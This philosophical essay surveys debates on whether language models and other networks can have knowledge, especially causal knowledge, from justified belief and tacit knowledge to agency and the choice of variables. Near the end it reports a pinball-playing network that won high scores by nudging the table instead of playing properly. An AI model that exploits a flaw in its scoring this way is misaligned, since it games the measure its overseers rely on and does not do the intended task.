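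*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) retells a similar case from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. A judge follows an impeccable procedure but convicts an innocent man because someone has fabricated the evidence. The real killer has secretly taken the man's place, so the judge sentences the right person by accident. To rule out such cases, Zagzebski requires the believer to reach the truth because of an intellectual virtue, such as care in weighing evidence. In practice, many independent studies on smoking protect both doctors and models, because if one turned out to be a fraud, the others would still support the claim.

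A language model can list these studies, but its answer may not depend on them. Fierro and colleagues asked a small version of Meta's Llama-3 whether platypuses are mammals. It answered yes and explained step by step that they have fur and produce milk, although they lay eggs. When asked separately, it answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which implies that platypuses aren't mammals. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the model had a justified true belief but not a coherent one. An internalist could reasonably object that the explanation may have played no part in the model's original answer.

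One way to find out whether a model responds to reasons is to change its evidence. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis H after learning E should be

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

If evidence E is irrelevant to hypothesis H, then P(E | H) equals P(E), and learning E should not change one's confidence in H. A doctor who learns that her patient owns a blue car should remain just as sure that smoking causes lung cancer. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that language models were confident and accurate when given true evidence, but irrelevant evidence made them less confident and less accurate, and they responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. The models in that study are now old, so newer ones may do better.

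*The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that language models have beliefs or knowledge, and proposes judging only whether the available evidence justifies the confidence of their outputs. If a model says a parcel will arrive on Tuesday but has no access to tracking data, its assertion is unjustified whatever happens inside the model. "Smoking causes lung cancer" would pass this test, but an invented figure for the number of cases would not. The test is a sensible way to judge a chatbot's answers, but an encyclopedia would pass it too, so it can't show whether a model has anything that an encyclopedia lacks.

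### Gomes and Shyam's argument for justified true belief

Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, argue that a system trained to predict the next word can know things about the world. Their argument has these steps:

1. Knowledge is justified true belief, on any current definition of these terms that doesn't exclude non-humans from the start.
2. A model has a belief if, for example, it gives consistent answers when someone asks the same question repeatedly.
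3. A belief is justified if it came about in a reliable way. The believer need not have had any direct experience of the subject.
4. People put a great deal of knowledge about the world into the texts that models learn from. Training on these texts, and later training on good answers, reliably connects facts to the models' internal states.
5. So language models can have justified true beliefs about the world.

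Many critics reject the third step. In 2020, Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people on separate islands. The octopus learns to predict their messages but has never seen anything on land, so Bender and Koller conclude it could never understand what the messages mean. Gomes and Shyam reply that people are in much the same position with viruses and quarks, which they know about only through instruments and theories.

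This reply relies on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who defines evidence as knowledge that someone uses in a successful inference to further knowledge. Kepler's elliptical orbits, for example, were evidence for Newton's law of gravity, even though Kepler had inferred them from Tycho Brahe's observations. Bird also points out that he remembers the melting point of lead, 327.5 °C, but not learning it.

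The reply works well for smoking, because even a doctor who treats smokers can't directly perceive that smoking causes lung cancer.

The fourth step also holds for this claim. If smoking had been harmless, researchers would probably have discovered this, later texts would have reported it, and a model trained on those texts would have answered differently. The imagined model with the simple rule about habits would still have given the same answer. But training on text makes a model's answers depend reliably on the facts only for claims that researchers have properly tested.

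The second step of the argument is the weakest, because a recorded message also gives the same answer every time. Replacing that step with Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief would make the argument stronger.

Gomes and Shyam also argue that AI systems must have produced knowledge because people have built on their results. Go players have learned new strategies from programs, and biologists have learned about protein folding. If these results served as evidence, and evidence is knowledge, the results were knowledge. But climatologists also build on tree rings, and they do so using their own knowledge of what the rings show. A biologist may similarly rely on her own knowledge that a reliable program predicted a certain shape. So this argument doesn't establish that the program knew anything.

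### Tacit knowledge

The philosopher Martin Davies (1990) described a kind of knowledge that requires neither written rules nor conscious belief. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies his account to language models.

A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if someone could read the rule off it, as with a program whose database contains "smoking causes lung cancer". A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour happens to match the rule. Budding's example is a network that tells cats from dogs. Its answers may fit a rule about pointy ears and an alternative rule about slitted pupils equally well, so they don't reveal which rule guides it. Tacit knowledge lies between the two. The rule is not written down anywhere, but it describes an internal structure that guides the system's behaviour. Davies sets three conditions:

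- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs stand for something.
- Causal systematicity: if several pairs of inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a single internal mechanism produces all of them. Davies calls this mechanism a "causal common factor".
- Syntactic structure: inputs of the same type share some property that leads the system to process them with the same mechanism.

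Suppose a network completes three sentences with the word "lungs": "Smoking causes cancer of the", "Cigarettes most often lead to tumours in the" and "To look for cancer in a smoker, doctors first check the". Altering the mechanism behind one answer would also change the other two if the same mechanism produced all three, but not if the network had memorised them separately.

Davies thought that neural networks could not meet the third condition. The word "coffee" produces slightly different activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no single property is common to every input about coffee. Budding replies that the account does not require an identical property. Language models represent words with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, and she argues that this similarity is enough to make the models process similar inputs in similar ways.

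Budding's main evidence comes from Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 edited the weights in a middle layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The new location usually carried over to reworded questions, and unrelated facts mostly stayed the same, as one would expect if the edit had changed a common factor. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to carry over or affected other facts. Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the method may not have found where the model stores the fact.

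Budding describes tacit knowledge as a "causal-explanatory structure", but the causes in this structure, like Othello-GPT's board state, are inside the model. A model could have such a structure for the location of a tower, which is not a causal fact, so tacit knowledge in this sense need not be knowledge about causes.

Davies's conditions place no limit on the subject matter, so the account could extend to causal claims. The common factor would then have to lie behind the answers that depend on causation and not behind those that depend only on correlation. Suppose researchers try to edit a model so that it accepts Fisher's suggestion that some other factor leads people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. The results would show what the edited state had stood for:

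| Question | Answer before the edit | After editing a state for the causal claim | After editing a state for the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do smokers get lung cancer more often than others? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would quitting lower a smoker's risk? | Yes | No | No |
| Would a ban on cigarettes prevent lung cancer? | Yes | No | No |

If the first answer stayed the same and the other two changed, the model would have a mechanism specifically for the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. The edits Budding discusses do not test this, because they concern facts such as where a tower stands.

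It is also questionable whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge. After the edit by Meng and colleagues, the model met Davies's conditions for tacitly knowing that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome as well as it had met them for Paris. Nobody can know something false, so the conditions would at least have to require that the rule is true. Budding acknowledges other doubts, for example that people can have tacit knowledge of a grammatical rule without the concepts needed to state it. She leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense.

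### Knowing how and having a rationale

Gomes and Shyam concede that language models lack some practical knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle. By contrast, Gillies (2024) holds in *Deep Learning and Knowledge* that deep learning mainly provides practical knowledge.

He starts from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's account of knowing how. A witty person knows how to make good jokes but can't give a recipe for them. When AI researchers in the 1970s asked experts for the rules behind their skilled work, the experts often couldn't name any. We can usually find out whether someone knows how to play chess by playing against them, without asking for reasons.

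Gillies contrasts this with knowledge with a rationale, which a theory explains and several kinds of evidence support. People in the ancient world saw countless times that day turns to night within 24 hours. But, as Leibniz pointed out, travellers to Nova Zembla in the Arctic found that this isn't true everywhere. Astronomical theory explains the pattern and where it breaks down, and observations of planets and tides support it indirectly. Gillies's argument about deep learning runs as follows:

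1. Networks can recognise images, translate and play Go about as well as people or better. When people do these things, they are exercising know-how, so networks provide know-how too.
2. To give a finding a rationale, people have to connect it with the rest of human knowledge and explain it by theories or causal laws.
3. People can't do this with a finding that they can't understand, and most networks are too large to understand. The network that won a famous image-recognition contest in 2012 already had 60 million weights.
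4. So deep learning does not generally provide knowledge with a rationale.
5. Causal knowledge is always knowledge with a rationale, so deep learning does not generally provide causal knowledge.

He supports the last step with the example of lung cancer. Heavy drinking is strongly correlated with the disease, almost certainly because heavy drinkers tend to smoke heavily. Deciding which correlation is causal takes theory and indirect evidence. In another example, Ancel Keys found that countries where people ate more saturated fat had more deaths from heart disease. Genes might have explained why so few Japanese people died of it, but Japanese emigrants who ate an American diet had about the same rates as other Americans. Experiments on rabbits then suggested a mechanism, and a randomised trial gave further support for a causal link.

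Gillies allows for exceptions. Researchers have had some success making networks intelligible, and people who know a network's training data can sometimes work out what it has learned.

His argument fits the hospital's network well. It is less convincing for language models, which can explain in plain English why scientists think that smoking causes lung cancer. Their weights may be unintelligible, but a judge's brain cells are too, and Gillies still credits her with a rationale because she can state one that stands up to challenge. As with the platypus, it is hard to show that the stated rationale supports the model's answer. The fifth step is also too strong for everyday knowledge. A patient who remembers that smoking causes lung cancer, but has forgotten every reason for thinking so, would ordinarily count as knowing it.

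The philosopher Jun Otsuka draws a similar distinction, taken from Ernest Sosa, between animal and reflective knowledge. Animal knowledge is a direct response to the facts, for example through perception or memory, with little or no reflection. Reflective knowledge also includes understanding how the fact fits into a wider whole and how one came to believe it. According to Gillies, Otsuka thinks it is hard to deny that deep learning models have some animal knowledge, but not clear that they have reflective knowledge or will acquire it.

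The hospital's network might have animal knowledge that a particular patient is at high risk. A language model might have animal knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, if absorbing the claim from text counts as a kind of memory. To have reflective knowledge, the model would also need some grasp of how it came to hold this belief. Repeating a general description of how language models learn would not be enough.

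### Whether skill at prediction or control is enough

The hospital's network predicts lung cancer well, but it could be relying on stained fingers, which don't cause cancer, so predicting a disease well is not enough for knowing its cause. Control looks more promising as a test of causal knowledge, because a system that can reliably prevent a disease must be changing something that affects whether people get it.

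Suppose a health service uses a network to decide who receives a leaflet. In a group of 1,000 people who smoke and drink heavily, the leaflet persuades 200 to give up both. If 10 per cent of smokers and 1 per cent of non-smokers get lung cancer, and quitting lowers the risk to that of a non-smoker, cases fall from 100 to 82. The network becomes very good at sending the leaflet to people who will respond. But it would be just as successful if drinking were the cause and smoking were harmless.

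The network might also have a second leaflet, which persuades 200 people to give up only drinking. Using it would leave 100 cases if smoking is the cause, but 82 if drinking is. A network that learned to use the first leaflet but not the second would have information that distinguishes the two habits. Skill at control therefore brings knowledge of how to produce an effect with the available actions, but it reveals the underlying causes only as far as those actions can distinguish them.

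A person can also know a cause without such skill. A doctor who has never managed to persuade a patient to quit smoking still knows that smoking causes lung cancer.

### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents rated their agreement with five definitions of knowledge on a scale from 1 to 5, then answered some general questions. In the table, "agreed" means a score of 4 or 5, and "disagreed" means 1 or 2.

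| Definition or question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is true belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Knowledge is justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge is basic, and nothing simpler defines it | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Knowledge is belief that comes from intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge is belief that helps one predict correctly | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |
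| Can non-human entities know things? | 22% no | 7% no |
| Should knowledge have a different definition for non-humans? | 33% yes, 30% no | 44% yes, 34% no |
| Do language models know things now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Could language models know things in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

The definition of knowledge that the philosophers liked most may partly explain why they doubt that current models know things. Fierro and colleagues interpret it as requiring that only truthfulness lead a model to its belief, whereas next-word training rewards a model for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. But the computer scientists also liked this definition, and they were much more willing to say that models know things.

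The survey was small, and the 11 per cent of philosophers who answered yes about current models were about six people. The respondents were volunteers, mostly from mailing lists and research groups, and they answered in or before 2024, when models were much weaker. Fierro and colleagues also suspect that the word "useful" in their statement about prediction misled some people. The survey asked about knowledge in general, and the respondents might have answered differently about knowledge of causes.

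### How each account judges the example

The verdicts below concern the claim that smoking causes lung cancer and a language model that correctly answers questions about that claim, including questions about quitting.

| Account | What it requires | Language model | Hospital's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards | An accurate, coherent, uniform internal state that the model uses | Possibly, but use in causal reasoning needs testing | No |
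| Reliable true belief | A true belief from a reliable process | Yes, if it has beliefs | No |
| True belief held for reasons | Evidence on which the belief depends | Unclear, as stated reasons may play no part | No |
| Tacit knowledge | One mechanism behind all the answers that depend on the claim | Possible but untested | No evidence of it |
| Knowing how | Skill at a task | Yes, at answering questions | Yes, but only at predicting illness |
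| Knowledge with a rationale | Support from theory and varied evidence | Disputed, since it can state a rationale | No |
| Animal knowledge | A direct response to the facts | Yes, if learning from text counts | Only of a patient's risk |
| Reflective knowledge | Understanding of the belief's origin and place in a wider whole | Not evident | No |

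## Whether only an agent can know causes

A doctor who thinks smoking causes lung cancer can persuade patients to quit and see whether fewer fall ill. Some philosophers believe all knowledge of causes depends on being able to act in this way. If they are right, a network that only predicts the next word can't know what causes what, however good its answers are. Three of these philosophers argued this in reply to the psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul, who had argued that language models have at least one kind of knowledge.

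### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

Yildirim and Paul (2024), in *From task structures to world models*, grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which they define as "knowledge gained by using next-word generation as an instrument". In their 2023 preprint of the article, they explain it in terms of abilities. Their example is that a ball balances more easily on a box than a box does on a ball. A model has instrumental knowledge of this fact if it can work it out when asked and can also do a wide range of other tasks.

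People ordinarily have what Yildirim and Paul call worldly knowledge. A person who knows that it is easier to put a ball on a box than a box on a ball uses a world model, which would include the shapes of the two objects and how each moves when pushed.

Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 the question about the ball and the box ten times, and it was right every time. When they wrote "sphere" and "cube" instead, it was wrong eight times out of ten. They suggest that the model may have compared how plausible the two phrases were, given which words tend to occur together. This would work better for common phrases than for rare ones.

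This test was a single pair of questions put to GPT-4, a model from 2023. A newer model that answered both correctly might have a world model, or it might only have read more about spheres and cubes. It would be more informative to ask what happens when the objects are changed. For example, anyone who knows why it is hard to balance a box on a ball can see that it becomes easy if someone slices the top off the ball and glues the rest to the floor, flat side up.

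Instrumental knowledge can exist with very little worldly knowledge. Yildirim and Paul give the example of translation, which computers now do well mostly through statistical methods rather than formal analysis of meaning. A program could translate "smoking causes lung cancer" into good French without any information about what happens to people who quit, so instrumental knowledge doesn't require knowing how one thing depends on another.

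A language model may have instrumental knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, that quitting lowers the risk and that scrubbing stained fingers does not. But the definition of instrumental knowledge doesn't require these pieces of knowledge to be connected. The model could have learned each answer from different sentences, and it might then fail when asked about an intervention that nobody has written about. Yildirim and Paul can therefore be right about instrumental knowledge even if no language model has causal knowledge.

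### How prediction might produce a world model

Yildirim and Paul suggest that a model could gain some worldly knowledge through compression. A language model has far too few weights to memorise its training text, so it has to store the text's regularities in a shorter form. A world model is one such form, because a few variables and the relations between them can account for many sentences.

Suppose a body of text reports whether each of 20 objects balances easily on each of the other 19, for a total of 380 reports. In a simplified world, a network could reproduce all 380 by storing just 20 facts about which objects have flat tops, plus the rule that things balance easily on a flat top.

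As Yildirim and Paul acknowledge, there are many ways to compress the same data. The network could instead store a list of the objects that are good to put things on, with no information about why. This also takes 20 facts and reproduces all 380 reports. The two networks would make different predictions only if someone changed an object's shape, and compression alone gives no reason to expect a network to store shapes rather than the list.

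Yildirim and Paul admit it takes "a leap of faith" to think that language models recover this kind of structure. They find some encouragement in Othello-GPT's representation of the board, and in a language model that researchers at Meta trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. A linear probe could predict from that model's activations which parts of a protein touch when it folds. But Othello-GPT learned from over a million games on a board of 64 squares, each with its own symbol. Nobody knows whether ordinary text covers its subjects as densely, and people don't write with a separate symbol for each part of a situation.

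The evidence from ordinary text is weaker. Abdou and colleagues compared the distances between colour words inside language models with the distances between the colours as people see them. The correlation was roughly 0.2, so one set of distances accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in the other. Patel and Pavlick gave larger models a few examples from one part of the colour range, such as the reds, and the models did better than chance on the other colours. Yildirim and Paul consider the weak correlation significant because colours have a simple structure and people write about them a lot. These results are also about which colours are alike, not about causes.

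They expect most language models to have partial worldly knowledge at best, because detailed world models take a lot of computation and many tasks don't need them. A rough model is enough to tell whether spilled water will run left or right, while predicting its exact path takes a much more detailed one. Training would produce detail only where it improves performance on common tasks. The orbit networks fit this suggestion fairly well, since the one that made the best predictions had learned the shape of the orbits more precisely than the force behind them.

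### Maps, abacuses and traffic lights

Goddu, Noë and Thompson's 2024 reply, *LLMs don't know anything*, objects that Yildirim and Paul treat language models as agents when the models are only tools. A map doesn't know the way home, they argue, and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. The people who make and use these tools have the knowledge.

They also object to the term "instrumental knowledge". Psychologists normally use it for what an animal learns about the results of its own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. Yildirim and Paul are free to define the term differently, but the rat does differ from a network that has only learned to predict text, because the rat has evidence from its own interventions.

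Goddu and colleagues then argue that prediction could never make up for this. Someone who sees coloured lights on a wall in the order green, yellow, red, over and over, could soon predict the next colour, but would not know that the colours come from a traffic light outside the window, or what would change them. They conclude that no amount of prediction from observations can provide the notion of making something happen.

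As the example shows, a longer sequence of colours wouldn't reveal where they come from, just as more pairs of values wouldn't distinguish the three models that fit the same data. But text contains much more than a sequence of colours. It might include a report that the colours vanished when somebody lowered the blind and stayed when somebody switched off the lamp. A network that learned to predict how such reports continue would have information about what the colours depend on.

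Goddu and colleagues could reply that the network would treat the blind as one more predictor, without any idea that lowering it made the colours vanish. It is hard to say what this further idea consists of. Citing Pearl and Woodward, they describe causal knowledge as knowledge of what makes a difference. On Woodward's account, an intervention must have the right causal history, but a human need not carry it out. If a network correctly distinguished the results of seeing and doing across many new cases, it would have the difference-making information that these theories describe. If it still lacked causal knowledge, that would have to be because of how it got the information or what sort of thing it is.

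### The three leaps of faith

Goddu and colleagues take up Yildirim and Paul's phrase and say that crediting language models with causal knowledge requires three leaps of faith, not one. If we refuse to make these leaps, we get the following argument:

1. A model of something doesn't become the thing it models. Developers built ChatGPT to seem like someone who writes and answers questions, so the fact that it seems to know things does not make it a knower.
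2. A program that links words by their probabilities does not thereby know about a subject, even if people can see that its outputs reflect the truth about that subject.
3. Only agents can do or know anything, and language models are not agents. They perform people's tasks and have none of their own.
4. So language models don't know anything, including what causes what.

The premise about models is true of many things. For example, a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulated abacus gives correct sums, so a simulation can do some of what the original does. The two sides disagree about whether knowledge is more like rain or more like addition, and the comparison with maps can't settle this. Maps are also unusually passive tools, because the marks on a map stay the same however it is used, and the user has to work out the route.

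The premise about linking words is correct if it means that good outputs alone don't establish knowledge. The doctor with the printed sheet also gave good answers. But the premise doesn't rule out that the program links words using an internal model of the subject, which researchers can look for with probes and interventions.

Most of the argument therefore rests on agency. Something can be a tool and still know things. For example, people breed and train guide dogs to serve people, but a guide dog can know the way home. Goddu and colleagues would presumably answer that a dog is a living animal with its own needs. They write that human beings learn by making the differences they need and want to make in their lives as social, biological organisms. That statement combines a claim about where causal knowledge comes from with a claim about what kind of thing can have it.

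### What children learn by acting and by watching

*The development of human causal learning and reasoning* (Goddu and Gopnik, 2024) reviews how children come to understand causes. Like many animals, children learn to control their own movements. They also learn to change their surroundings in targeted ways, which fewer animals do. Only humans go on to develop abstract theories, invent complicated technology and imagine how the past might have gone differently.

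A 2010 experiment by Bonawitz and colleagues supports the view that children can learn to predict an effect without seeing its cause as a way to produce it. Children watched a block slide across a stage and touch a base, after which a toy plane wired to the base began to spin. Two-year-olds learned to expect the plane to move when the block arrived. But when they had the chance to make the plane spin themselves, they generally didn't push the block against the base, while four-year-olds did.

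The same study found that the two-year-olds did succeed if an agent had started the block moving, if the object causing the effect was in direct contact with the object showing it, or if the experimenter described the events in causal language. Their success after seeing an agent act fits the claim by Goddu and colleagues that children's concept of cause develops from their experience of goal-directed actions, which for them includes other people's actions as well as the child's own. The benefit of causal language counts somewhat against the idea that words can't contribute. But these children had already spent two years pushing, dropping and throwing things, and the words may only have prompted them to apply a concept they already had.

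Older children can work out quite complicated structures by watching. In 2007, Schulz, Gopnik and Glymour used a toy with a switch and two gears, A and B, which both turned when the switch was on. An adult removed one gear at a time and turned the switch on again. As Goddu and Gopnik point out, each candidate explanation corresponds to an intervention on something specific, and here removing the gears separates the explanations:

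| How the toy works | With A removed | With B removed |
|---|---|---|
| The switch turns each gear separately | B turns | A turns |
| The switch turns A, and A turns B | B stays still | A turns |
| The switch turns B, and B turns A | B turns | A stays still |

Preschool children used this sort of evidence to identify the right structure. Once they knew how the toy worked, they could also predict what would happen when someone removed a gear. The adult's interventions were as informative as the children's own would have been, because a test gives the same evidence about the gears no matter who carries it out.

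One risk of learning from others is copying their actions without learning which ones matter. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* describes "overimitation", in which children and adults copy every step of a complicated action, including steps that contribute nothing to the result. A child might learn to tap a box with a feather before opening it, and so be able to open the box without knowing which step opens it. The article adds that nothing in the training of language models is designed for causal inference. This is a reasonable concern, but a system can acquire an ability that its training wasn't designed to produce.

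Comparisons with other animals also count against giving the learner's own actions too large a role. Other primates act on the world all the time, but they seem to learn mainly about the effects of their own actions, and mostly in settings that matter to their way of life. Human causal knowledge is unusual because it also covers what other people do and events that nobody brings about. If acting were the main source of causal knowledge, apes should know much more about causes than they appear to.

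### Causes that nobody can act on

People know that the moon's gravity causes the tides, though nobody has ever moved the moon. Geologists also have good evidence that an asteroid, which nobody could have diverted, killed off most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. If people could know only the causes they had acted on, they would know no causes in astronomy and very few in history.

A defender of the agency view can reply that people understand these causes by extending ideas they first got from handling things. A child who has pulled a toy on a string has some idea of what it means for the moon to pull on the sea. This is plausible, and the experiments with children don't refute it, because every child in them had been acting since birth. People who have been almost completely paralysed from birth would be a better test, but even they can usually affect what happens by moving their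 eyes or crying.

But the reply does weaken the objection to language models, because it allows someone to know about a cause without having acted on it, provided that she has a general concept of causing. To exclude language models, one would have to show that this concept can come only from acting, and not from many descriptions of other people's actions. The theorem about robust agents doesn't show this. It proves that agents who cope with enough interventions must have learned causal structure, not that only agents can learn it.

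### Whether language models act

By 2026, people were using language models to run programs, operate software and carry out experiments, and the results of each step were added to the text the model read next. This made the claim that language models don't do anything harder to defend than when they only answered questions.

Suppose a language model in the room with the coloured lights can see the wall through a camera and control the lamp and the blind. When it switches off the lamp, the colours stay. When it lowers the blind, they disappear, and when it raises the blind, they return. The model then has evidence that the colours depend on something outside, which it could not have got by predicting more colours, however many. It is no longer in the situation that Goddu and colleagues described.

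Acting and getting feedback are not enough for causal knowledge. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. If someone disconnected the heater, the thermostat would keep signalling to it indefinitely. A system that knows what warms the room should notice that the signal has stopped working and look for the reason. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* sets a similarly high standard for AI systems that would work as scientists without supervision. They would have to reconcile contradictions in what they read, weigh evidence and identify gaps in human knowledge. The article also warns that a language model's fluency can hide mistakes, and that researchers may need separate models based on causal reasoning to check its conclusions.

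Researchers could test for some of this by letting the model control ten devices in the room and counting how many tests it takes to find the one that matters. If it tried the devices one at a time in random order, without repeating any, it would need 5.5 tests on average. If it could switch off several devices together, it could halve the candidates each time and never need more than four tests. A model that did this with unfamiliar devices would be choosing its actions for the information they provide. The researchers could then secretly rewire the room and see whether the model revised its conclusion.

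Another difference is that the results of a model's actions often don't change its weights. They remain in the text of that session, and the model begins the next session without them unless it has kept notes or its developers train it on what happened. This limits what the model can learn over time, but not what it can find out within a session. A man with severe amnesia can likewise find out which switch works a lamp by trying them, and he knows which one it is until he forgets.

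### Whose goals they are

Goddu and colleagues could accept all this and still say that the model is performing someone else's task, because only the user wanted to know where the colours came from.

But people often learn about causes while pursuing other people's goals. A laboratory technician may test a drug because her employer tells her to, without caring whether it works. If she finds that it lowers blood pressure, she knows that it does. The model in the room also sets some goals for itself, since nobody told it to try the lamp before the blind.

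The technician does have needs. She wants to be paid, and she may be embarrassed if she gets the result wrong. It isn't obvious that a language model has any such needs. Training adjusts its weights when its outputs are poor, but it doesn't follow that a poor output is bad for the model. If knowledge requires that something be at stake for the knower, language models may well lack knowledge even when they run experiments competently.

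It isn't clear why knowledge of causes in particular should require having needs. Suppose two systems run the same experiments, draw the same conclusions and give the same answers to every question about interventions and counterfactuals, but only one of them has needs. Someone can reserve the word "know" for that system, but would then have just as much reason to deny that the other knows that Paris is in France. The argument from needs is therefore about knowledge in general and gives no special reason to doubt that a system without needs can know causes. The title of Goddu and colleagues' paper is consistent with this, since it denies that language models know anything at all.

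Copying raises a further problem for the view that a knower must have acted. Suppose developers train a network on the results of its own experiments until its weights contain what it found out, and then copy the weights to a second computer. The copy has never acted. If it knows what the original knows, a knower need not have acted itself, as long as something it learned from did. If it doesn't, two networks identical in every weight differ in what they know.

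Most people would probably say that the copy knows whatever the original does. Anyone who accepts this can't deny that a language model has causal knowledge just because other people performed the actions described in its training text. The remaining difference is that text, unlike a copy of the weights, doesn't preserve everything that was learned. It includes only what its writers noticed and thought worth writing down.

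## Whether networks and people divide the world into the same causes

People can only write about causes they have words for. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer needs one variable for smoking and another for the disease. A network that learns this claim from text gets both variables from people. A network that learns from measurements might form different variables, including some that nobody has named. This matters because some variables are much better than others for stating what causes what.

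### Total cholesterol and the choice of variables

Philosophers call the question of which variables to use in causal claims the problem of variable choice. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate it with an invented example. Researchers conclude from observed data that high cholesterol causes heart disease, so they recommend diets that lower it. They don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. In the example, 20 per cent of people have high HDL and 40 per cent have high LDL, independently of each other:

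| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

Among people with medium total cholesterol, 61 per cent have heart disease. A network given only the total would learn this figure and be right on average about new patients from the same population. But if a treatment brought someone's total to medium, their risk would be 10 per cent if only HDL was high and 80 per cent if only LDL was. Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore has no single effect on the risk of heart disease, and Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous.

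A randomised trial would not solve this problem. If researchers tested a drug that left patients with high HDL and low LDL, they would find a risk of 10 per cent. They could not tell from the results that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could produce a risk of 80 per cent. So training a network on experiments protects it against hidden common causes but not against a badly chosen variable.

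Programs that infer causes from patterns of independence can go wrong in the same way. Spirtes and Scheines add a second disease that only HDL causes and a third that only LDL causes. A program that assumes all manipulations are unambiguous will conclude that changing total cholesterol has no effect on the second disease. But raising the total by raising HDL would increase the rate of that disease from 20 to 90 per cent. A program that allows for ambiguity avoids this mistake, but it can answer only two of the twelve questions about which measured variable affects which, while the other program can answer six.

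Whether a variable is good also depends on the effect in question. In another version of the example, everyone with medium total cholesterol has a 30 per cent risk of heart disease, whatever their mix of HDL and LDL. Total cholesterol is then a good variable for heart disease but still a poor one for the disease that only HDL causes. Causation remains objective, because once someone has asked about a particular effect, facts about the body determine whether different mixes with the same total have the same result.

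The example simplifies the medicine. Drugs that raise HDL have mostly failed to prevent heart attacks, so HDL may itself be a poor causal variable.

Suppose doctors know only about total cholesterol, and a network learns to predict heart disease from detailed chemical readings of patients' blood. To predict well, the network would have to distinguish patients with a 10 per cent risk from those with an 80 per cent risk, even though both groups have the same total cholesterol. It might then have a variable that the doctors lack.

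### Functional concept proxies

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, argues that networks form something like variables of their own, which he calls functional concept proxies. A functional concept proxy is something inside a network that functions as a concept in certain tasks but not in others, much as a shareholder's proxy can vote for her at a meeting but can't spend her money.

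One of his examples is SciNet, a network that Iten and colleagues trained to predict the position of a swinging pendulum from its past positions. The network had to pass all its information through a layer that included three units for storing what it had learned about the pendulum. After training, one unit tracked how strongly the pendulum was damped and another tracked the spring constant in the equation for its motion, although nobody had given the network either concept. The third unit was barely active.

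In another example, from particle physics, Chang and colleagues trained a network to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions. Physicists would usually look for such a particle by calculating its mass from the energies and momenta of the particles it decays into. The team removed the information about this mass from the data by weighting the collisions so that every mass was equally common. The network then did no better than guessing in one of the two theories they simulated. In the other, its performance fell to that level only after they also removed information about the angles at which particles flew off. The network had been relying on these quantities, though the test doesn't show that any single internal state represented mass.

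Boge doesn't consider these proxies full concepts, because concepts connect with one another and can gain new connections. A person who learns about damping can connect it with friction, oil and car suspensions, but SciNet can't. He also discusses a network that generated pictures of bedrooms, some of which contained greyish-violet smudges. He argues that if the network treated smudges as belonging in a bedroom just as beds do, it had probably learned which pixels go together rather than what a bed is.

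His argument is convincing for networks with one narrow task. It is weaker for current language models, which connect many subjects, and people make strange mistakes too. A network could have useful information about a cause whether or not we call its internal state a concept.

### Clever Hans and Actually Smart Hans

Clever Hans was a horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof, but he was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. AI researchers call it a Clever Hans problem when a network succeeds by using a feature that stops being predictive outside its training and test data. For example, physicists who train a network on simulated particles have to assume a mass for them. The network may learn to rely on that mass and then miss a real particle with a different mass.

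Boge also describes a network that played a computer version of pinball better than people do. It hardly used the flippers and instead nudged the table so that the ball kept rolling over a high-scoring switch. A real pinball machine would have ended the turn after a few strong nudges, but in the computer game, nudging did cause high scores.

Boge's "Actually Smart Hans" problem is the opposite case. Here a network succeeds because it has found features that hold up across a large body of data, but that people can't recognise and may have no concept for. The network's predictions would then improve while scientists fell behind in understanding them. Boge argues that this is likely to happen but doesn't identify a definite case. SciNet was easy to interpret only because physicists already knew about damping and could check whether a unit tracked it. If they hadn't understood the system, they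 would not have known what to compare the units with.

Photographs of the back of the eye provide a plausible real example. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could distinguish men's eyes from women's in such photographs. Given one photograph of each, it would score the man's higher for "male" about 97 per cent of the time. Eye doctors had not known that the photographs contained this information.

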